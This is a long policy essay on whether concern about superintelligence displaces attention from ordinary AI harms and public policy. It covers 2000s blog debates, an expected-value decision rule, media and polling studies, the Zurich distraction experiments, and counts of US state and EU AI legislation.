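At the Singularity Summit on 8 September, Hughes had already offered a position between the two camps. He thought machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years and would probably be very dangerous. He admitted that he had believed in such machines since he was about twelve and that his reasons were "not entirely rational".

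He wanted singularitarians to keep worrying about AI but give up their millennial certainty. He said that someone convinced that nuclear war is coming has a psychological problem, but someone who fears it and works for arms control is behaving sensibly. He asked his audience to treat AI the same way and gave them a list of things to do.

Hughes thought futurists should be talking to the officials who ran the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which about forty countries had signed and which restricts trade in arms and in some software and supercomputers. He also suggested international cooperation on AI that would fund the study of its social effects, as the Human Genome Project had done with 5 per cent of its budget. He wanted governments and security firms to build defences against self-willed software. He suggested that states might license powerful systems, as they license drivers, and that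 perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, just as only governments should own nuclear weapons. Some technologies, he thought, might need a ban. He told an audience that wanted the Singularity soon that delaying it might sometimes be better than dying.

The rest was social policy. Hughes expected machines to replace most human work by the middle of the century, and he wanted to change how income depends on work by paying everyone a general wage out of what the robots produced. Otherwise, he thought, people would see the machines as a threat to their livelihoods and to their children's chances of going to college.

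In the comments on a 2009 post, jimf also attacked this position. He said that Hughes was ready to regulate something nobody knew to be possible, and called this a nascent left-wing authoritarianism. Carrico disagreed with jimf. He thought accountable authorities were right to regulate software whose costs and benefits were shared unfairly, but that talk of "Turing Police", the force that restrains AIs in William Gibson's fiction, stirred people up without making anything clearer. Hughes and Carrico were closer than their quarrel suggests. Both wanted public regulation, and Carrico mainly wanted it to start from existing software.

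Much of Hughes's programme would be useful even if superintelligence never came, since ordinary automation puts people out of work and ordinary viruses damage computers. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) similarly argued that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence arrived. Such policies are easy to defend because they don't depend much on a forecast. A state monopoly on superintelligence, by contrast, would accomplish nothing if superintelligence never arrived.

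### A rule for deciding

For measures that do depend on a forecast, somebody has to decide how much probability is enough. The student took an example from medicine. If 90 per cent of new HIV drugs fail in trials, nobody should pay more than a tenth of what a certain success would be worth, but the right price isn't zero. Nobody in the exchange wrote this out as a formula, but it leads to a simple one. Preparing for a danger pays when

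p × L × r > c

Here p is the probability of the danger, L is the loss if it comes, r is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and c is the value of the policy that the government gives up in order to prepare. Without preparation, the expected loss is p × L. Preparation reduces it by p × L × r, and this saving has to be larger than c, measured in the same unit.

**An illustrative example, with invented numbers.** A government has $100 million. If it spends the money on child health, it will save 20,000 lives, so c is 20,000. Alternatively, it can fund research on preventing an AI disaster that would kill a billion people. Suppose the disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and the research would prevent one thousandth of the loss. Then

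0.05 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 50,000

The research saves 50,000 lives on average, so it is the better choice. If it would prevent only one ten-thousandth of the loss, it would save 5,000 lives on average, and the government should choose child health instead.

The people on Carrico's blog argued far more about p than about r, although r can reverse the answer just as easily. Szilárd was right about the danger, but his patent prevented none of it. Except for the student, they said little about c. The student estimated that a career's donations could prevent more than 50,000 childhood deaths in Africa, and would support work on AI only if it did more good than that.

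The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. The student saw that if political institutions were about to improve greatly, five years of preparation starting a decade later might be worth more than twelve years starting at once. But computers would get faster in the meantime, so an AI that arrived later might grow in power more abruptly. The philosophical work on what goals such a machine should have might also take a long time. Brundage thought the difficulty of keeping highly intelligent systems safe justified research in 2015, even if the systems were decades away. He also reported serious doubts about a sudden takeoff, such as the economist Robin Hanson's argument that innovation comes from too many places for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Such doubts are reasons to lower p or L, but not to set either to zero.

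jimf objected to the whole business of putting numbers on such things. In the comments under Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), the student asked him what probability he meant by "extremely, extremely dubious", and he answered that a number would only give a false sense of precision. He had a point. Jones, in the comments on Soft Machines, mentioned six authoritative forecasts, made between 1997 and 2001, that had put the price of oil in 2007 at around $18 a barrel. Oil was by then above $80, and forecasters know far more about oil than about superintelligence. Jones thought that AI as capable as a person would need conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

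But people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. A parliament that spends nothing on a danger has in effect judged that p × L × r is smaller than c. One enthusiast claimed to have nearly written a dangerous AI over his Christmas holiday. jimf soon put the chance that an amateur could do this at "a fat zero", and the student agreed. Carrico also put the probability of the scenarios close to zero, while declining to discuss whether they were feasible.

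A government can avoid much of the false precision by asking what probability would change its decision. In the first version of the example, that probability is 2 per cent, so the government only needs to judge whether the danger is more likely than that. The student wanted a professional survey of AI researchers, like the ones climate scientists conduct, to help with such judgements, and offered to help pay for it.

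jimf also feared fanaticism, and quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell held that when a mistake would be disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. If there was the slightest chance that the theology behind it was false, burning a heretic was wrong. The student replied that this principle would forbid most political campaigning and medical research, because one person's effort hardly ever has a better than even chance of success. That is true, but a failed research project doesn't burn anyone. Russell's caution applies to measures that do certain harm for the sake of an uncertain benefit, such as emergency powers or an attack on another country's computers, and these should have to meet a higher standard than a research grant.

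jimf had a second worry, that people who think the Singularity will decide humanity's whole future can justify anything. The student called this "a big concern" but said that poverty raised it too. If $1,000 saves a life, then someone who could embezzle $10 million and give it to charity has a real moral dilemma.

The trouble in the formula comes from L. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that the spending ranks above any hospital for almost any p. The student found Bostrom's argument for giving priority to the far future convincing, so jimf wasn't inventing this position. A finance minister can't use a rule that gives the same answer whatever the evidence. It would be more useful to count only the people likely to be alive when the danger comes, and to ask for evidence about p and r that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. The invented example passes this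 test with some room to spare, but a real proposal might not.

### The list of 2007, checked in 2026

The student also asked what would have to happen in AI before Carrico and jimf agreed that it deserved serious effort, and suggested six developments. jimf said the first four would be "pretty interesting". Carrico never adopted the list, so he isn't committed to it, but it has the advantage of having been written in advance.

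| Development suggested in 2007 | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Translation better than 90 per cent of human translators | Probably, for ordinary text in widely used languages |
| Object recognition better than people's | Yes, on a standard test |
| Understandable proofs of major open problems in mathematics | Yes |
| Medical care planned and started by AI, including surgery | No |
| A simulated mouse brain that can run a mouse's body | No |
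| A theory of intelligence that most computer scientists expect to yield human-level AI within five years | No |

Mathematics is the clearest success. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI described its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A computer has checked the proof. The student had asked for proofs that people can follow, and some of the new ones are short. In *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that Anthropic's Claude had settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces in five pages.

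Computers passed the test of object recognition much earlier. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human error rate was about 5.1 per cent, but that figure came mainly from one trained volunteer. Naming what is in a photograph is also easier than making sense of a busy street.

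Translation is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have ranked machines against a large sample of professionals. In *Transforming machine translation* (2020), Martin Popel and colleagues had judges compare a computer's Czech versions of English news stories with those of a professional agency. The judges thought the computer kept the meaning better but the agency wrote more fluently. Machines have improved a lot since then and would probably beat nine in ten translators on a news report, but this is much less certain for a poem or a language with few written texts.

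Medicine is further behind, mainly because of the surgery. *SRT-H* (Ji Woong Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carried out one stage of gallbladder removal, without human help, on eight organs from dead pigs. That is impressive, but it is much less than caring for a living patient from diagnosis to recovery. The mouse is also some way off. In 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse's cortex of nearly ten million neurons, but the simulation did not control a body.

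The sixth item was a trap, the student explained, because by the time most computer scientists expected human-level AI within five years, it would be too late for some of the preparations. Computer scientists still don't agree that it will arrive that soon, and they have no accepted theory of intelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers can be checked and open-ended ones.

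The list left out writing software and doing AI research, which now looks like the most important ability because Good's intelligence explosion would have to start with it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) estimated the length of task, mostly in software, at which AI fails half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour, and the best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

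### What remains of Carrico's argument

These results badly weaken jimf's argument that nobody had shown powerful AI to be feasible, and they weaken Carrico's claim that people gain nothing from thinking about it. In September 2007 Carrico told singularitarians to worry about existing malware instead of "made up non-risks". Someone who had spent the following years working out how to test and restrain a very capable AI would have had something to test by 2026. None of this proves that superintelligence is near, since a machine can do brilliant mathematics and still be poor at open-ended work. But there is now some evidence for the danger, unlike for Professor Zed's goofog.

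Carrico's political argument is less affected. He never objected to democratic deliberation about risks, including existential ones, and told the student so, but he asked who would do the deliberating. The formula doesn't settle this, because someone has to choose the numbers, and an AI company and a health ministry will value a cancelled vaccination programme differently. None of the six developments on the list concerns who owns the machines or who pays when they go wrong.

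A working machine also does not prove that its promoters were right about politics. Amor Mundi quotes Henry Ford, who wrote in 1929 that the aeroplane, the radio and the cinema would soon bring the world to a complete understanding, and eventually to a United States of the World. All three inventions worked very well, but ten years later aeroplanes were bombing Warsaw.

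## Public worry and news coverage

Unlike Carrico, later researchers have counted newspaper stories and asked people what worries them, largely because of a quarrel that broke out in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The open letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Within days more than 2,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May, calling for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind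 and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, responded to the first letter on 31 March in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They complained that the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. But they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic images, so the two sides disagreed more about which dangers deserved publicity than about which measures to take.

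Many academics agreed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. In June the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Bender, writing in Scientific American, said that company laboratories were steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

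These critics all worried about the present harms of AI. A few made a complaint closer to Carrico's, which was about ordinary policy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by the machine-learning group fast.ai, asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as the pandemic, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and climate change.

Some researchers replied that people could worry about both, including Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time magazine. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) went further and accused the journal Nature of forgetting a basic safety rule, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. These replies don't settle whether talk of superintelligence takes attention away from other subjects.

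Hardly anyone in 2023 offered evidence on whether talk of superintelligence distracts from ordinary public policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into premises that a critic would have to prove. In one version, talk of extinction distracts by creating hype and investment. A critic who argues this must show that both grew, that the talk caused the growth, and that the growth took attention away from present harms. The second premise is especially doubtful, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

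### Limited attention

News researchers had a theory of distraction long before ChatGPT. Jian-Hua Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that public attention is a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains only at the expense of others. An evening newscast on an American network had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times had room for about eight. New channels could carry more news, but Zhu thought the audience was the tightest limit. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

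Zhu put the theory into an equation for the change in the share of the public who call an issue the country's most important problem:

ΔP = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

Here P is the share of people concerned about the issue, and Q is the share concerned about a rival issue. M is the amount of recent news about the issue, and N is the amount about its rival. The first term, recruitment, represents people who shift their concern from the rival to the issue because of news about the issue. The second term, defection, represents people who shift the other way because of news about the rival. The constants b and c measure how strong each effect is. If there are several rivals, each has its own pair of terms.

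Zhu tested the equation on 48 weeks of American news and polls from June 1990 to April 1991, when the main public concerns were the federal deficit, the Gulf War and the recession. The deficit and the war competed for public concern, as he expected. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as allied armies gathered, while deficit news drew concern away from the war when the federal government shut down in October. But news about either subject made people worry more about the recession. Zhu suggested this was because reporters kept speculating about how the deficit or the war would affect the economy.

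The recession offers some support for the idea that fear of superintelligence and concern about biased algorithms can grow together. People who read that AI might kill everyone may become more willing to believe that it discriminates against job applicants. But closely related subjects can also compete for attention. After the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, media attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, although both were blamed for the disaster.

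Zhu acknowledged weaknesses in his test. The three issues accounted for only about 40 per cent of the poll answers, and his national totals can't show whether any one person stopped worrying about one issue and started worrying about another.

Psychologists have asked that question about individuals. Under the finite pool of worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so someone who becomes more worried about one threat becomes less worried about others. The finite pool of attention is the same idea applied to what people notice and think about. Attention can fall while worry doesn't, since someone can stop reading about a danger and still consider it serious. The opposite hypothesis is affect generalisation, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes as worry spilling over from one threat to the next.

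COVID-19 gave almost everyone a large new worry at the same time, which made it an unusually good test of whether a new worry displaces old ones. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to the virus and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

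British results were similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even after three months of lockdown, 55 per cent chose climate change as the bigger threat to the future of the world, while 33 per cent chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

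This is fairly strong evidence against the simple idea of a limited pool of worry, but it may not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession, and suggest that climate change had since become a permanent worry for many people. Biased algorithms were a much newer concern in 2023, and perhaps easier for other worries to displace. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

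CU Boulder (2020) described experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening, and more worth reducing, simply because the researchers had just directed their attention to it. If attention has this effect over months as well as minutes, people will gradually see a danger as less serious after it drops out of the news, even if their worry holds up at first.

### Shares and amounts

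A drop in a topic's share of news coverage is easy to mistake for a drop in the number of stories about it. A hypothetical newspaper might publish 2,000 stories a year and triple its coverage of AI.

| Subject | Stories before | Stories after |
|---|---|---|
| Future risk from AI | 10 | 150 |
| Present harms of AI | 90 | 150 |
| Everything else | 1,900 | 1,700 |

Stories about present harms have fallen from 90 per cent of AI coverage to 50 per cent, but their number has risen from 90 to 150. The fall in share alone doesn't show that talk of superintelligence has displaced them. There might still have been more of them without that talk, if editors would have published 300 stories on AI anyway.

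In a newspaper of fixed size, the 200 extra stories on AI also displaced stories on other subjects, which may include health and education. So Carrico's claim about ordinary policy can be true even if the claim about present harms is false. But 60 of the 200 extra stories are about present harms, so people who want more coverage of biased algorithms are competing with a hospital reporter for space, just as people who fear extinction are.

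Unless the total number of British tweets more than doubled, people were tweeting less about the climate. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5 per cent of the total, so adding them would have reduced the climate share only from 0.145 per cent to about 0.143 per cent, and it fell much further than that.

Newspaper coverage of AI has grown. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for ones that contained both a term for AI and a word for risk, such as "threat" or "crisis". Such articles made up 0.31 per cent of the paper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025, with most of the increase after 2022. Not all of this coverage displaced other subjects, because its recurring themes included employment, health care and education.

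Shen also used the themes' vocabulary to match them to seven broad types of AI risk. No theme matched system safety, which covers both severe failures of advanced AI and everyday faults. The Journal did mention human extinction, as in a headline Shen quotes about a "Godfather of AI" who fears it, but the topic wasn't prominent enough to form its own theme. Discrimination, one of the present harms that critics most wanted covered, didn't match any theme either.

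A broader count gives more detail. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the open letters. They used a language model to find the harms that each article attributed to AI and to sort them into the same seven types. An article could count under several. These were the five largest types in American articles:

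| Type of risk | Share of US articles |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

Superintelligence can account for only part of the 20 per cent for system safety, because that category also includes chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about faults of that kind, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. So during the years when critics complained most about distraction, American news sites covered jobs, inequality, pollution and fraud much more than superintelligence. The study included only free articles and doesn't show how coverage changed from month to month, so it can't rule out that superintelligence temporarily displaced other topics in the spring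 of 2023.

Carrico had also said that superlative talk feeds panic. North American news is gloomier than news from China, India and the Middle East, whether or not it is about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 articles on other subjects, all from 2022 to 2024. In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33.1 per cent if it was about AI and 40.8 per cent if it wasn't. North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the general gloom of North American news. Most of the extra caution therefore seems to come from how North American newspapers cover the world rather than from a special fear of AI.

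*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research of this kind is still scarce. It mentions an older analysis of thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better health care. Testing Carrico's claim would require counting any stories on schools or hospitals that newspapers dropped to make room for AI, and none of these studies did that.

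Google searches and social media reflect the public's interests rather than editors' choices. In 2023 searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring's warnings about extinction than in the months before. Several prominent critics of those warnings, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster than before. These increases could reflect the general excitement about AI. After an adjustment for that excitement, searches about copyright and AI ethics were slightly lower when searches about existential risk were higher, while searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, were slightly higher. Most other topics showed no clear effect. The adjustment assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these figures can rule out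 a dramatic collapse of interest but not a modest loss.

### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence on public worry comes from three online experiments that tested the distraction claim directly. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

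The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's immediate dangers, the third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in topic but not in style.

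Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each of several possible effects, how likely each effect was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the first experiment, the researchers had asked only about capability. They realised that people might be mixing up likelihood and impact, so they separated the two in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

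The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, with the P value in brackets, adjusted for the large number of tests. The P value measures how often chance alone would produce an effect at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Judgement (scale) | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
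| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, though only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the effects on their views of immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 of a point out of ten, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't repeat this result, and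 a rough calculation from the published figures suggests it is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 of a point at most.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, though one would expect the end of humanity to score higher than job losses. Perhaps they weren't picturing extinction when they answered, or had already rated job losses near the top of the scale.

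Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, welcomed the paper and said he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because AI ethics campaigners and AI safety campaigners had often benefited from each other's work.

The experiments have several limits. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also seen a year of stories about extinction, so the researchers were measuring the effect of slightly more exposure. Finally, newspaper readers see a story about extinction in place of another story, but the control group read nothing.

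The results are also based on what people say, and participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up. Some were asked whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI and how important they thought other social issues were, but the article gives no results for either question. The second question was the closest the experiments came to testing Carrico's claim, so the published results don't show whether someone who has just read about superintelligence cares less about hospitals, schools or energy.

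In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. In 2025 Brookings, an American think tank, was still advising policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks because resources were limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An official with limited time may have to drop one subject to take up another, even if worried about both.

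### Polls in 2026

Concern about AI was widespread in the United States by the autumn of 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

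These figures show that the fear has spread far beyond the mailing lists of the 2000s, but they don't show how much it matters to people. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction and rarely think about it. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a Centre for Future Generations paper on winning public support for governing AI, argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If that is right, the warnings have probably diverted little public effort from other issues.

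The polls also don't test whether worry about AI has replaced other worries. Each question covers AI on its own, so a person can answer yes to it and to a similar question about the cost of health care. The polls that Zhu used in 1990 were better suited to the purpose because respondents had to name the most important problem facing the country. A pollster who repeated that question every month could see whether fewer people name health and education when more people name AI.

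## Laws and government time

A legislature can't debate two bills in the same hour. Lawmakers have few expert staff, and they sometimes give up one measure to pass another. A new concern can therefore displace an old one in a legislature even if people continue to worry about both. If talk of superintelligence displaces ordinary policy, some of the loss should show in the laws that pass.

### How one bill can displace another

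Many American legislatures meet only briefly. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and Oregon and North Carolina hold shorter ones (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, 2025). Legislatures with longer sessions still face deadlines. California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of its 2026 session (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

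In their 2005 book *The Politics of Attention*, the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner described how committees let a legislature work on many subjects at once, while the full chamber and its leaders can handle only a few. A bill on superintelligence is therefore unlikely to delay a school bill that is still in an education committee, though the two may later compete for time on the floor. Bills on extreme risk are more likely to delay bills on AI's present harms, because both often need the same committees and the same few specialists.

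States have tried to find more specialists. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) counted 34 states that were studying AI. Of these, 24 had created a special group, which adds some capacity, and ten had given the job to an existing committee, which has to fit it around its other work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US House of Representatives may also create a special panel, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

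Legislators may trade away one measure to pass another, even when they have time for both. Suppose some members of Congress want safety tests for the most powerful models but lack the votes. They might win over the industry's allies by agreeing to cancel state laws on biased hiring software. Job applicants would then lose their protection because of a measure about extreme risk.

If concern about extreme risk crowds out concern about present problems (displacement), bills on present problems should fall as bills on extreme risk rise. If interest in one kind of danger instead brings interest in the other (complementarity), both should rise. Bill counts alone can't prove either hypothesis, because ChatGPT could have increased both kinds of bill and a hostile president could reduce either kind.

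### Counting American state laws

State legislatures have passed most of the AI laws in the United States. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but Congress passed very few of them.

| Year | State AI bills introduced | State AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 191 | 14 |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 |

The 2023 figures, including those for Congress, come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the last row comes from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). These trackers define an AI law differently. For 2025, Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159 laws, while MultiState counted 144. By the centre's count, states had passed 121 laws by July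 2025, so 2026 was slightly behind 2025's pace.

MultiState also sorted the 144 laws of 2025 by what they require:

| Type of law | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes and other misuse by individuals | 67 |
| Duties on private companies that make or use AI | 28 |
| No duties, such as setting up a study group | 27 |
| Duties on government bodies only | 22 |

Only two of the 144 laws, one in California and one in New York, dealt mainly with the safety of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. Laws on extreme risk thus rose from none in 2023 to two, while all other AI laws rose from 14 to 142. That fits complementarity, although the spread of chatbots and image generators would explain most of the increase even without talk of extinction.

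Introduced bills show a similar balance. Of the state bills tracked in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), 2.9 per cent concern frontier and foundation models and 5.4 per cent fall under a separate "AI safety" category. Government use accounts for 14.6 per cent, automated or high-risk decisions for 11.7 per cent, employment for 9.6 per cent and health for 8.8 per cent.

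These numbers give a rough upper limit on the time legislators could have spent on extreme risk. If each of the two frontier laws took ten times as much work as an average AI law, they would account for 20 units of work against 142 for all the others, or about 12 per cent of the total. Failed bills take time too, and California's legislators spent a good deal of it on one that the governor vetoed in 2024, so the share there could have been higher. Even so, these figures give little support to the claim that superintelligence kept legislatures too busy to deal with deepfakes.

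In 2026, states kept passing laws on both everyday uses of AI and frontier safety, but many more on everyday uses. By July they had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or partner) and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier safety bill, which has since become law. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York approach, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

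By contrast, protection against biased algorithms weakened. All of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills against algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such protection in 2026. In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law with a weaker one based mainly on notices. This looks like displacement, since biased software was one of the harms critics most feared people would forget.

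But the retreat seems to have had other causes. Brennen and colleagues attribute it partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes. Colorado was facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had not passed a frontier law, so it did not weaken its existing law in exchange for one.

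The federal government also influenced which AI issues states legislated on. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, but exempted child safety and data centres. By July 2026, 29 states had passed an AI law that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and child safety was a common subject. The order is a better explanation for the failure of a discrimination bill than anything Yudkowsky wrote.

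Carrico's claim was about schools and hospitals, and the counts are weaker evidence on that because they don't show whether, for example, a school-funding bill failed for lack of time. American state legislatures receive well over 100,000 bills in a busy year, and AI bills made up roughly 1 per cent of the total in 2025. Some of those are also ordinary policy, since a law on how health insurers use AI is a law about health insurance. Legislatures didn't neglect other technology either. States passed 345 technology laws in 2025, including those on AI, 45 per cent more than the year before. Of the eight categories that Brennen and colleagues track, only cryptocurrency declined.

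### What four laws cover

Bill counts treat a one-page ban and a vast European regulation as equals, so it helps to look at what the best-known laws contain.

| Law | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Bans eight practices, such as social scoring; strict rules for AI in hiring, schools, credit and policing | Makers of the largest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents |
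| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Very little | Safety plans, audits and a means of shutdown, to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Very little | Published safety plans and incident reports; covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Very little | Much the same duties as SB 53; incident reports within 72 hours |

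The EU AI Act is the more useful test because the bill changed while the debate about extinction grew. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, banned four practices and had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added those rules after ChatGPT appeared. They also expanded the list of banned practices to eight, adding emotion recognition at work and scraping photographs to build face-recognition databases. The preamble's list of systemic risks includes loss of human control and help with weapons, but also discrimination and disinformation. Concern about powerful models therefore added to the law without removing the older subjects.

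Implementation has been less encouraging. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed postponing the strict rules for hiring, schools and credit. The Commission said the technical standards weren't ready. It had also come under heavy pressure to cut regulation, so the proposed delay has explanations other than superintelligence, but it would affect the people the critics of 2023 were worried about.

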